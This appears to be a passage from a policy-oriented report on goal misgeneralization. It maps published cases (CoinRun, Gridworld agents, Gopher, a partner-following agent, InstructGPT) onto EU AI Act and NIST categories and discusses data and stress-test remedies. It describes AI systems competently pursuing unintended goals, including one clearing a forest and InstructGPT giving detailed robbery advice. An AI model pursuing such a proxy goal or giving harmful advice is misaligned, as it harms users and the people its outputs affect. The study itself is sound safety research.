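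| ISO/IEC vocabulary, 2022 | Robustness | Not excluded from robustness | Depends on what counts as performance |
| OECD principle, 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Not mentioned, but covered once it causes undesired behaviour |

A supplier who promises the hotel a "robust" camera could therefore be promising protection from the teenager if the word is meant as in the 2019 guidelines, but not if it is meant as in Article 15(4). The hotel would have to ask separately whether the camera works without a lifeguard.

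### A new name in research

Langosco and colleagues originally used the term "objective robustness failure". They later replaced it with "goal misgeneralization", which they took from Shah and colleagues, and noted the change in a footnote without arguing for it.

The new name, "misgeneralization," is better than "objective robustness," which sounds like robustness that somebody has measured objectively. A "robustness failure" also suggests that a system had the right goal and lost it under strain. The coin agent gave no sign of having had the right goal, since it ran to the right both during training and afterwards. "Misgeneralization" correctly places the mistake in what the agent learned from its examples, before anyone moved the coin. However, an official looking for research on robustness would have been more likely to find it under the old name.

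The problems may still be related despite the new name. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with the reliance on unreliable features in models that learn from labelled examples, and they mention a debate over whether adversarial examples are "bugs or features". An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model err. The debate is over whether such inputs exploit a defect in the model or a pattern that helped it predict the right answer in training. In the second case, the attacker is using a proxy. For example, anyone who found out what the pool camera had learned could set off the alarm by putting on a lifeguard's shirt and standing up.

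### What the shared word gained

Treating a wrong goal as a lack of robustness lets existing law cover it. Suppose the pool camera counts as a high-risk system and the drowning happens after the Article 15 duties take effect. The investigating authority can start from the fact that the camera stopped detecting swimmers in trouble after it was moved to another pool. If the EU had instead required systems to learn the right goal, the authority would first have to establish what goal the camera had, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

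The shared word "robustness" also lets developers use existing robustness tests to look for goal misgeneralization. The coin experiment was an ordinary robustness test, and it revealed a wrong goal because Langosco and colleagues chose to move the coin. The camera's developers could run a similar test by filming an actor who pretends to struggle while the lifeguard stays seated. Europe doesn't yet have the full benefit for testing because its robustness standard is unfinished.

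### What it cost

The main danger of using one word for three problems is that people may apply a remedy for one and believe they have dealt with another. Developers often respond to poor natural robustness by making the training data more varied. In CoinRun that was not enough, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it.

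The pool camera's developers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an inspector reports after the drowning that the camera "lacks robustness". The developers add thousands of clips with glare, rain and crowded water, and some with printed patterns on the swimmers. In every clip of a swimmer in trouble, a lifeguard still stands up. The retrained camera gets better at spotting lifeguards in the rain and scores higher on tests for glare and attacks, but it still stays silent at the hotel. Far fewer clips, showing a swimmer in trouble while the lifeguard stays seated, would probably have helped more.

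The right remedy can lower a system's accuracy. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, and the pool camera shows one way this can happen. At a staffed pool, the lifeguard's movements are a useful clue because a trained person may notice trouble before it is visible on camera. Training the camera to ignore the lifeguard may therefore slightly reduce its accuracy at staffed pools. A developer who thinks robustness means keeping the old score would be tempted to undo the repair.

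A regulator can avoid much of this problem without changing the law. It could ask the provider to state whether each measure protects against an attacker, a change in conditions or a wrong goal, and to show the test that supports the answer. The camera's developers could have reported their work on glare and printed patterns, but they would have had nothing to report on what the camera does when the lifeguard stays seated.

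## Documented examples sorted into regulatory categories

Shah and colleagues described five examples of goal misgeneralization in 2022. They come from two simple games (Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld), an arithmetic task for DeepMind's language model Gopher, the agent that followed a bot around coloured spheres, and InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Nobody sells any of the five as a high-risk system. If the legal duties did apply, and a compliance officer had to file each failure under Article 15 of the EU AI Act and under NIST's framework, the choice of heading would tend to determine who worked on the problem and what they tried.

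Under the paper's definition, a system that pursues an unintended goal counts as goal misgeneralization only if quick tuning would get it to do the intended task well. This capability condition is hard for an officer to check, because perhaps no one has tried the tuning.

### Shields and trees

In the game Monster Gridworld, an agent kept gathering shields it no longer needed. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, contact destroys the monster and uses up the shield, and the agent loses no points. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, then let it play the otherwise unchanged game for 200, long enough for the shields to destroy all the monsters.

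An officer might well choose reliability, which NIST defines partly by how long a system performs as required. Article 15's demand for consistent performance would also fit. Both categories suggest that the agent deteriorated over time, but it still reached shields efficiently, and its score would have kept rising because it ate some apples along the way. An alarm set for falling scores or collisions would not have gone off. The loss is visible only when the agent is compared with one that switches to apples.

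The team did not get this clean result on the first try. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online post about the paper, one of the researchers recalls that the agent at first ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, until the team made the monsters faster. At another stage, the agent never learned to plan a path and seemed to wander, which would have counted as a lack of skill.

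The agent in Tree Gridworld earns points by chopping down trees, and it never stops training. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to leave enough of them alone. At first the agent was too clumsy to do much damage. Then it learned to chop as fast as possible and cleared the whole grid. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but the researchers note that recovery would have been impossible if the game had been changed slightly to make extinction permanent.

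The agent caused the distribution shift itself by clearing a forest; nobody altered the game between training and use. The paper treats everything the agent had experienced up to a given moment as training and everything after it as the test.

This resembles the feedback loop in Article 15(4), since the agent keeps learning and its outputs change its later inputs. But the duty concerns *biased* outputs, a term that fits felled trees poorly, and it treats the loop as the danger. Feedback would have strengthened the original mistake in the triage example, whereas in Tree Gridworld the experience of a bare grid gave the agent a chance to learn restraint. Breaking the loop by freezing the agent at its most productive would have made the wrong goal permanent.

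The tree-felling case fits better under NIST's safety heading, because NIST's definition of safety includes danger to the environment. Someone could still easily file the case too late, because anyone tracking the number of trees felled per hour would have seen it rise until the trees ran out.

A sceptic could say that the agent never had a wrong goal, only an incomplete understanding of how forests work, and that it behaved well once it had the facts. It already had the skills to chop more slowly, so in that sense it was capable of the intended task. Whether it was capable in the full sense depends on whether knowing that trees run out counts as part of the skill, which the definition doesn't settle.

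### "What's 6?"

For the arithmetic task in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher a prompt with ten worked examples. Each contained an expression with two unknown values, such as *x* + *y* − 3, and the model had to ask for those values before calculating. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked questions like "What's 6?" before giving the right answer.

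Let *u* be the number of unknown values and *q* the number of questions. The intended rule was

*q* = *u*

whereas Gopher's behaviour fits a rule of asking at least once, which in its simplest form is

*q* = max(*u*, 1)

The two rules agree for every value of *u* except zero. Trying one unknown and then three would have been a genuine test under changed conditions, and Gopher would have passed it.

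An accuracy score would miss the needless questions even in tests with zero unknown variables, because it counts only final answers, and these are correct. The robustness gap is therefore zero. There is also no attacker and no danger, so the case fits none of the headings in Article 15. Under NIST's framework, the officer could report that the system isn't valid for its intended use, but only if someone had written down that it should not ask needless questions.

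The habit is harmless in an arithmetic exercise. But a system with the same habit that ordered medical tests could order a blood test for every patient, including those whose records already contained the result, even if all its diagnoses were correct.

The researchers designed this task to see if a model could come to value gathering information for its own sake, and it worked at once. Another idea failed. They guessed that a model used to summarising news might come to insist on real-world facts, and would therefore invent some when summarising essays that had none. One of them recalls that the model did sometimes make up facts, but that its behaviour was generally too strange to look like the competent pursuit of a goal. They left the test out of the paper. An officer could easily have classified this failure as an accuracy problem, since invented facts are one whatever produced them.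 Of these two failures, the one that was easier to classify looked less like goal misgeneralization.

### Following a misleading partner

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues built the sphere-following agent to study imitation (*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, 2023). When Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following that partner.

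The scoring rules show why competence made things worse. The first sphere always earns a point, each correct sphere after that earns another, and each wrong one costs a point. An agent that follows a misleading bot through *k* spheres therefore scores

1 − (*k* − 1) = 2 − *k*

Suppose an agent has time to visit 12 spheres. It scores 12 if it follows a good partner, −10 if it follows the misleading one, and 0 if it stands still. A faster agent following the misleading partner visits more spheres and loses more points. Being wrong every time also takes guidance, because in a game with five spheres, an agent that picked its next sphere at random would gain and lose points about equally often.

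A tester who counted only correct spheres would miss this. The follower would score 1 out of 12 and the motionless agent 0 out of 12, so the follower would look slightly better.

Bhoopchand and colleagues used a more elaborate measure of how well an agent learns from an expert. Let *E* be the expert's score, and let *A*<sub>full</sub>, *A*<sub>half</sub> and *A*<sub>solo</sub> be the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, leaves halfway and never appears. Then

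CT = ½ (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>) / *E* + ½ (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>) / *E*

The researchers designed CT for good experts, and there it works as intended. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, and one that follows perfectly and remembers the route gets about 1. But an agent that faithfully copies the misleading bot (*E* = −10), and keeps copying after it leaves, also gets 1. Both of its scores with the bot are −10 and its score alone is about 0, so the negative signs cancel and the failure gets the same CT as a success.

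The same project used "robustness" to mean faithful copying, steady recall and success in unfamiliar situations, and the agent was very robust in these senses. In 1,000 trials where the expert demonstrated one of two equally good routes, every cycle the agent completed followed the expert's route. The project's earlier paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent could still succeed by following a bot with 50% noise in its movements, although its training had included no noisy bots. An officer who asked for an ordinary noise test would have received excellent results, because a bot with random noise in its movements stays roughly on course and is still worth following.

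This agent provides good evidence that a competent failure can be worse than a random one, because Shah and colleagues picked its videos at random, whereas they hand-picked the first videos they showed for Monster Gridworld. Tree Gridworld also supports the claim, because an incompetent agent could not have cleared the forest. The other examples don't. The agent with too many shields was at least safe from monsters, and Gopher wasted only a little of the user's time. How much harm a capable system does with a wrong goal depends on the goal and on how serious the consequences of mistakes are.

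### Attack, fault or missing skill

If a rival company had planted the misleading partner, the officer could classify the case as an attack under Article 15(5) and NIST's security heading. If the partner were a colleague's broken robot, the case would belong under robustness. The system would behave the same way in both cases, as with the pool camera's missing clips.

If the failure is classed as a cybersecurity problem, a likely remedy is for the system to admit only partners whose identity it has verified. That would keep out the rival, but the agent would still follow a verified partner that had the order wrong. Cutting off the attacker wouldn't be enough either. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent kept repeating a wrong route by itself after the bot that demonstrated it had left.

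They called this "objective misgeneralisation" and thought it unsurprising in an agent that had met only near-perfect experts. It is less certain that the case meets the capability condition. The agent could clearly run, jump and find its way, but in their test it could not solve the task without a bot. It could observe its rewards, so it could in principle have noticed that it was going wrong, but the intended goal also requires working out the correct order, which is harder.

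There is some evidence that the agent could have learned the missing skill. In a small empty world with four spheres, a simpler version of the agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order on its own by experiment. But this took further training in an easier world, and it's hard to say whether that counts as quick tuning. On a strict reading, the best-known example of competence with a wrong goal is partly a case of missing skill.

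### Whether InstructGPT belongs on the list

InstructGPT would answer harmful questions in detail, such as how to rob a grocery store. OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it may instead have learned to be informative even when the answer does harm. Shah and colleagues offer this only as a possible example because it is unclear what the training rewarded.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company's paper on InstructGPT, says they were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". If the training rankings favoured answers that gave advice on robbery, the model did what OpenAI had rewarded, and the case is specification gaming.

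The team's post proposes a test: how would the labellers have reacted if the model had politely declined? If they would have preferred the refusal, the model's answer is goal misgeneralization. OpenAI's training method gives this a numerical form. It turned the labellers' rankings into a reward *r*, fitted so that the difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. With *p* as the share of labellers who would prefer the refusal,

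*r*(refusal) − *r*(answer) = log (*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 24 of the 40 people preferred the refusal, the difference would be about +0.41 in its favour. If eight of them changed their minds, leaving 16, the difference would be about −0.41, training would push the model towards the robbery advice, and the case would move to the other category.

No one has reported measuring *p*. When Shah's team asked InstructGPT's developers, they guessed that labellers' scores for such answers would have varied widely. That is plausible, given that the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time on ordinary comparisons. The reward also came from a second model trained on the labellers' rankings. If that model had seen few questions about crime, it might have rewarded the advice even though most labellers would have rejected it, so the reward would have been wrong despite correct instructions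 to the labellers.

InstructGPT therefore doesn't belong on a list of established cases. Removing it leaves the sphere-following agent as the only example that the researchers found in an existing system without setting out to produce it. The other three show that goal misgeneralization can happen when someone designs a task to bring it out, but they give little idea of how often it happens otherwise.

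The robbery advice is a safety problem under NIST's framework, whichever explanation is right. Article 15 doesn't obviously cover it, even if the model were part of a high-risk system, because the advice may be accurate and the model may give it consistently. But the officer would need to see the labellers' instructions to choose a repair. OpenAI should change the instructions if they were at fault, but if they were sound, it should add harmful questions to the training data, with refusals marked as the better answer.

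### Overlaps and gaps

The table lists the most likely regulatory categories for each case. CoinRun and the keys-and-chests game would be easier to classify under robustness because their agents lost reward after the layout visibly changed.

| Example | What changed | Learned goal | Article 15 | NIST | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Longer episodes, in which the monsters ran out | Collect shields | Robustness | Reliability | The agent's skill was intact and its score kept rising |
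| Tree Gridworld | The agent's own chopping removed the trees | Chop as fast as possible | Feedback loop, with difficulty | Safety | Results looked best just before the collapse, and further learning corrected the mistake |
| Gopher | Expressions had no unknown values | Ask at least one question | None | Validity, if the requirements exclude needless questions | The final answers are correct |
| Sphere-following agent | The partner took a wrong order | Follow the partner | Robustness, or cybersecurity if someone planted the partner | Robustness or security | Following well is worse than standing still |
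| InstructGPT | Perhaps only the marking instructions | Be informative, even if it does harm | None clearly | Safety | Training may have rewarded the harmful answers |

When two headings fit, the choice between them often depends on facts outside the system. The sphere-following agent's failure falls under robustness or cybersecurity depending on who introduced the partner it follows. Tree Gridworld is a candidate for the feedback-loop duty only because its agent keeps learning. If the agent were frozen just before the collapse, it would still clear the forest, but the failure would fall under a different heading.

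The headings also group together cases that need different repairs. An officer would file both the misleading partner and the upside-down view, which left the sphere-following agent stuck, under robustness. An extra line on the form for the task the system was doing well when it failed would separate them. For the misleading partner, the officer would enter "following", and the developers should train the agent with partners that are sometimes wrong. The entry for the upside-down view would be "none", and the developers should work on the agent's vision. Gopher would need a different safeguard, since nobody has a reason to fill in the form when the answers are correct.

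## Representative training data as the remedy

Developers usually repair a wrong goal by changing the training data, which the EU AI Act regulates for high-risk systems. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the provider means the system to be used. Under Article 10(4), the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires.

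In an invented example, an exam board buys software that marks short science answers right or wrong. Education is one of the Act's listed uses, so assume the software is high-risk. One question asks why ice floats, and the right explanation is that ice is less dense than water. The provider trained the software on 100,000 correctly marked answers from last year's exam, drawn from every region and type of school. Under Article 10, this data would be hard to improve.

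### Where representative data work

Suppose all those pupils had typed their answers, but some schools still use pen and paper. The software misreads the handwriting and marks those answers more or less at random. Training it on scanned handwriting would fix this, and paragraph 4 arguably requires that anyway because handwriting is part of the setting. Once the training data include enough handwriting, a handwritten answer is no longer out-of-distribution, which is why representative data are the natural remedy for lost skill.

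Representative training data can also correct a wrong goal, provided that the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behavior in ordinary use. The agent that hoarded shields in Monster Gridworld had trained on episodes that usually ended before the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues trained some other agents on 100-step episodes and others on 200-step episodes, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. The two groups behaved almost exactly alike. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

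Training episodes of 100 steps were half as long as the test episodes, but long enough to include times without monsters. A developer who matched the length of the training episodes to that of episodes in use would have corrected the goal without knowing it was wrong. This is the best experimental support for paragraph 4 as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

### A proxy that holds in real life

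The marking software has a different problem. It learned to accept any answer that contains the word "density", because pupils who understand why ice floats nearly always use that word and pupils who don't rarely do. A little tuning would get it to judge the explanations, so this is goal misgeneralization.

Only one answer in 1,000 distinguishes the two goals. For example, one pupil correctly writes that a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water but doesn't use the word "density", while another wrongly writes that ice floats because of its higher density. Because the provider's data are representative, they contain such answers at the same low rate as real exams.

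Let α be the share of disambiguating examples. On all other answers, software that looks for the word gives the same mark as software that judges the explanation. On the disambiguating ones, the software that judges the explanation gets at most all of them right, and the software that looks for the word gets at least none right. Therefore

accuracy<sub>goal</sub> − accuracy<sub>proxy</sub> ≤ α

With α = 0.1%, software that looks for the word scores at most 0.1 percentage points lower than software that judges explanations. If software that judges explanations would score 98.0%, software that looks for the word would score at least 97.9%, and an assessor would have no reason to object.

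The test data would hardly reveal whether a model had learned the wrong goal. A representative test set of 2,000 answers would contain two disambiguating answers on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. On a test of that size, chance alone typically moves a score of 98% by about 0.3 points, which is three times the most that the wrong goal can lower the score.

Then a popular new textbook explains floating without the word "density", and the share of answers for which the goals give different results rises to 30%. The software can now lose up to 30 points, even though the provider's data accurately represented the exam when it collected them.

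Representative data work better when the disambiguating answers come mostly from one group. Suppose pupils who have only recently started learning in English make up 0.5% of candidates, and one in five of their answers separates the goals. The overall α is still 0.1%, but the software's accuracy for these pupils can fall by 20 points. Since paragraph 3 mentions groups of persons, a provider has good reason to collect enough of these pupils' answers and report accuracy for them separately. Doing so would expose the problem, but only because the proxy happens to fail for a group that somebody thought to check.

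One real example that Shah and colleagues collected from earlier research is software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The software was more likely to predict pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Because the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis, a larger and more representative sample from the same hospitals would have preserved the correlation.

### Adding examples that separate the goals

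The alternative is to make examples that distinguish the intended goal from other goals more common in training than they are in the real world. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels, or 2,000 of the usual 100,000. This reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further.

By the calculation above, an agent that ignored the coin would have given up at most 2% of the available reward in those training levels. Even that small loss made the failure much rarer. The bound shows how weakly training discourages a wrong goal, but it isn't enough to predict whether an agent will learn that goal.

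Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and varied the range of the coin's positions. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later collected coins throughout the level, so the training data did not have to include every position the agents later encountered.

Goal misgeneralization was harder to remove in the maze with the cheese in the corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, from size 1 to size 16. The agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because location was no longer a perfect proxy.

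A likely reason is that there was more than one proxy. In a five-by-five region, the cheese lies in the corner in only about one of 25 mazes, so nearly every maze separates it from the corner, but none separates it from the upper right part of the maze. For an agent that goes to that part first and then looks around, α is still zero. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that ran past the coin got no reward, even if the coin was only slightly out of its usual place.

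The share α therefore depends on both the data set and the proxy. A regulator couldn't sensibly require disambiguating examples to make up, say, 2% of every provider's data, because the same data may have plenty for one proxy and none for another.

### Searching for the worst levels

A developer could also use a program to search for cases where the system does badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a form of training that does this and compares it, in theory and in experiments, with ordinary training, which aims for the highest average score.

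The paper's first theorem generalizes the α calculation. Training never finds the perfect policy, so let ε be how far below the best average score it may stop, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere scores well enough for training to stop there. That policy can do badly if most levels in use separate the goals. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, not that training will produce it.

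The alternative uses *regret*, which compares a policy with the best one possible:

regret in a level = best possible score in that level − the policy's score there

*Minimax regret* training searches for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If we treat each exam answer as a level, the marking software has a regret of 0 on 999 answers in 1,000 and a regret of 1 on the remaining answer. Its average regret is 0.001, but its largest is 1. The adversary would give it the unusual answers until it stopped relying on the word.

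According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable also scores within ε of the best possible after a distribution shift, for any mixture of levels that the adversary could choose. The adversary could have picked the mixture that the system meets in use, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst case. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be perfect in every level, so the smallest achievable worst case is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best score under every such mixture has worst-case regret within ε of the smallest achievable.

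The experiments used three simple mazes and varied α, the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels put the cheese elsewhere. A version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped only slightly. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues also tested no smaller share above zero, so less than 2% might have worked there.

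The regret-based methods needed fewer disambiguating levels. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were disambiguating, and some worked with less. The strongest combination used the exact regret with ACCEL, a method that keeps high-regret levels and randomly edits them to produce similar ones. This combination was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tested.

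That result depends on information that developers rarely have. The researchers calculated the exact regret by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, but nobody has an algorithm that computes the best possible performance of a hiring or triage system. As a practical substitute, they estimated regret as the agent's highest score so far in a level minus its current average. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. High scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are rare, so the estimate probably understated how much the agent could still gain in the most instructive levels.

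The guarantee also weakens when the policy can't observe everything that matters, because there may be no single policy that is perfect in every level. The developer must be able to train in the disambiguating levels, and when the original data contained none, ACCEL could find them only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in those levels. If the exam board's examiners marked every answer containing "density" as correct, the adversary would have nothing to correct.

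### What Article 10 allows

Data chosen in this way are deliberately unrepresentative. The exam software's provider would have to add about 1,940 disambiguating answers to its existing 100,000 to raise their share from 0.1% to 2%, and 11,000 to raise it to 10%. In real classrooms, a much smaller share of pupils use the word "density" and get the explanation backwards.

A cautious lawyer might advise against adding them. According to *Recital 122*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider that trained and tested its system on data reflecting the setting where it will be used should be presumed to meet the relevant data governance measure. Recital 67, which the firm also reproduces, lets providers use certified outside services to verify their data governance. A verifier would find that the original 100,000 answers closely matched a real exam. The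 additions would make the match worse, and the provider would have to explain why.

The explanation should succeed, because Article 10 leaves room for such data. Paragraph 3 requires data to be "relevant", and answers that separate understanding from vocabulary are highly relevant to marking understanding. The data need only be "sufficiently" representative, and their statistical properties must be "appropriate", which need not mean identical to those of a real exam. Completeness depends on the intended purpose, and data with almost no correct answers in plain words are arguably incomplete for judging explanations. Paragraph 4 requires a provider to take the setting into account, which doesn't require matching how often everything occurs in it.

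Paragraph 3 also lets a provider meet these standards through a combination of data sets. The exam provider could keep its original answers as one set and put the 1,940 additions in another. It could also test the software on two samples, a natural one to support the accuracy it declares and another in which half the answers are disambiguating. An invented answer is not an error in the data as long as its mark is right. The presumption in Recital 122 does not require a provider to use only data that mirror the setting.

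It is less certain whether Article 10 ever requires disambiguating data. Paragraph 2 in the European Commission's text requires data governance to address data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and ways to fill them. If Article 15 covers a wrong goal, as the definition of performance suggests, a lack of disambiguating examples is such a gap. A provider that knows its software looks for "density" but does nothing about it would be in a weak legal position. Paragraph 2 also requires measures against biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, which would strengthen the case for requiring disambiguating data if the pupils who lose marks are mostly recent immigrants.

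But a provider who has never suspected the word can claim in good faith to have found no gap. Article 10 therefore permits providers to add disambiguating data, and probably requires them to once they know what their system has learned. Otherwise, it gives them a modest incentive to leave a representative data set unchanged. The Commission could remove that incentive by stating in guidance that such additions don't count against representativeness.

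### When nobody knows the proxy

According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty is that developers can't anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before release. Some features of the world never vary during training, so no sample can show what happens when they change. Their hypothetical example is an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants when the user asks for video calls.

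Paragraph 2 of Article 10 is a modest starting point because it covers the assumptions a provider makes about what its data measure and represent. The exam provider might write that the answers represent pupils' understanding, that pupils learned from current textbooks, and that correct answers use the usual scientific terms. The provider could derive a disambiguating example from each assumption, and the last would lead directly to "density". Article 10 doesn't require anyone to use the list this way, but doing so would take little effort.

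A language model can also suggest possible flaws in training data. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo samples of a mouse's routes through mazes with the cheese in the upper right and asked how the training might fail to teach a general goal. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. This is encouraging, but Langosco and colleagues had described the same maze two years earlier, and their description may have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 Turbo also named other possible flaws, which the researchers did not pursue, so a developer would need a way to decide which suggestions to follow up.

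Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that a developer might be unable to change the training mazes, which ruled out the obvious fix of moving the cheese during training. They had GPT-4 compare pairs of routes through mazes with the cheese in random places, and used its preferences to build a new reward for the rest of the training. This improved performance with the cheese placed anywhere for seven of the ten region sizes they tried. It did not help in the case that needed it most, where the cheese had always been in the same place during training (α = 0).

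Minimax regret training doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but someone still has to build a set of situations that includes the ones where the proxy fails. For example, an adversary that could only change the spelling in exam answers would never produce a correct explanation without the word "density". Developers can also search for unknown proxies by stress testing a finished system.

Another option is to train several models that all do well on the same data and refer cases to a person when they disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring the models to be unanimous may be too cautious. But the disagreements would help the exam board, because examiners could mark the disputed answers and the provider could add them to the training data, including unusual ones it would never have thought to write. If every model had learned to look for "density", however, they would all agree,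 and no examiner would see the answers they got wrong.

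## Stress tests and what they can reveal

A provider can also look for a wrong goal after training by running *stress tests*, which feed the system specially designed inputs to see how it behaves. A provider that must comply with Article 15 will probably run some anyway to show that its system is robust. Whether the tests expose a wrong goal depends on what the tester changes.

In an invented example, a benefits office buys software to pick out claims from people who need money within days. The provider trained it on 40,000 claims that experienced staff had sorted correctly. Most people in urgent need had first gone to an advice charity, which attached a covering letter to their claims. The software learned to pick out claims with a covering letter.

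### Degrading the input or separating the goals

A *degradation test* makes an input harder to read without changing the right answer. The provider might blur the scanned pages, add typing errors or reword some sentences. The software passes easily, because a blurred covering letter is still recognisable. A *disambiguating test* uses disambiguating examples, such as a claim from a family that has run out of food but has no covering letter. The software leaves that claim in the ordinary queue.

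*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes three kinds of stress test. Shifted tests measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs with added noise. Stratified tests compare performance across groups. Contrastive tests change one thing about a single example and check whether the output changes unexpectedly. Research on robustness relies mainly on shifted tests, and some reporting standards, including ones for medical AI, require them. The most concrete test in Spain's guide, which replaces words at random, also degrades the input. A robustness file will therefore normally contain tests on degraded inputs, perhaps with separate results for different groups.

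Contrastive tests, like the paired files in the ISO/IEC draft, are best suited to telling goals apart. A shifted test can also reveal a wrong goal if the shift happens to make the proxy fail, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. If the provider tried its software on claims from a town with no advice charity, accuracy would fall sharply, though the provider might attribute the drop to the handwriting in that town's claims.

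### Fifty copies of one model

D'Amour and colleagues published their study of *underspecification* two years before goal misgeneralization had a name. Underspecification occurs when a training process could produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model for recognising objects in photographs, varying only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, varying only the seed and starting values of the last training stage. The table shows each group's average accuracy, followed in parentheses by the standard deviation across copies in percentage points. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

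| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

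The researchers found similar effects in medical software. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, although the researchers call that result exploratory.

A provider that tests a single copy may therefore report a stress-test score that is partly luck. But the variation doesn't show what any copy was relying on, and pixelation may simply destroy a model's skill. Some wrong goals would produce little variation. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which a misleading clue improves the ordinary test score. For example, software for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous.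 Every copy would tend to learn such a clue, so the copies would fail in the same way.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, reports that researchers have since applied such stress tests to medical imaging, language and clinical prediction. It also describes a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares explanations of how different copies reach their outputs. This could help the benefits office if the explanations pointed to the covering letter for one copy and the claimant's bank balance for another.

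### A key without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw the whole of a small grid as text and chose one step at a time to reach a goal square. The researchers first reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult. None made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so a robustness file that contained only these results would look excellent.

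The researchers then added a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, so the model needed the key. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its steps were optimal. In another version, they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal steps, 75% led towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

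Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from the model's training, since keys often go with progress in games. A tester could check this by replacing the key with an object that has no such associations.

A model that ignored the key would still move towards it roughly half the time, depending on the layout, because every move in a grid leads either towards the key or away from it. It would also take the route with the key about half the time if it had no other reason to prefer one route. The percentages are well above half, but less striking against that baseline than against zero. The researchers also report that the success rate fell from 75.5% to 71.4% when the key was on one of the two routes. With about 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could easily be chance.

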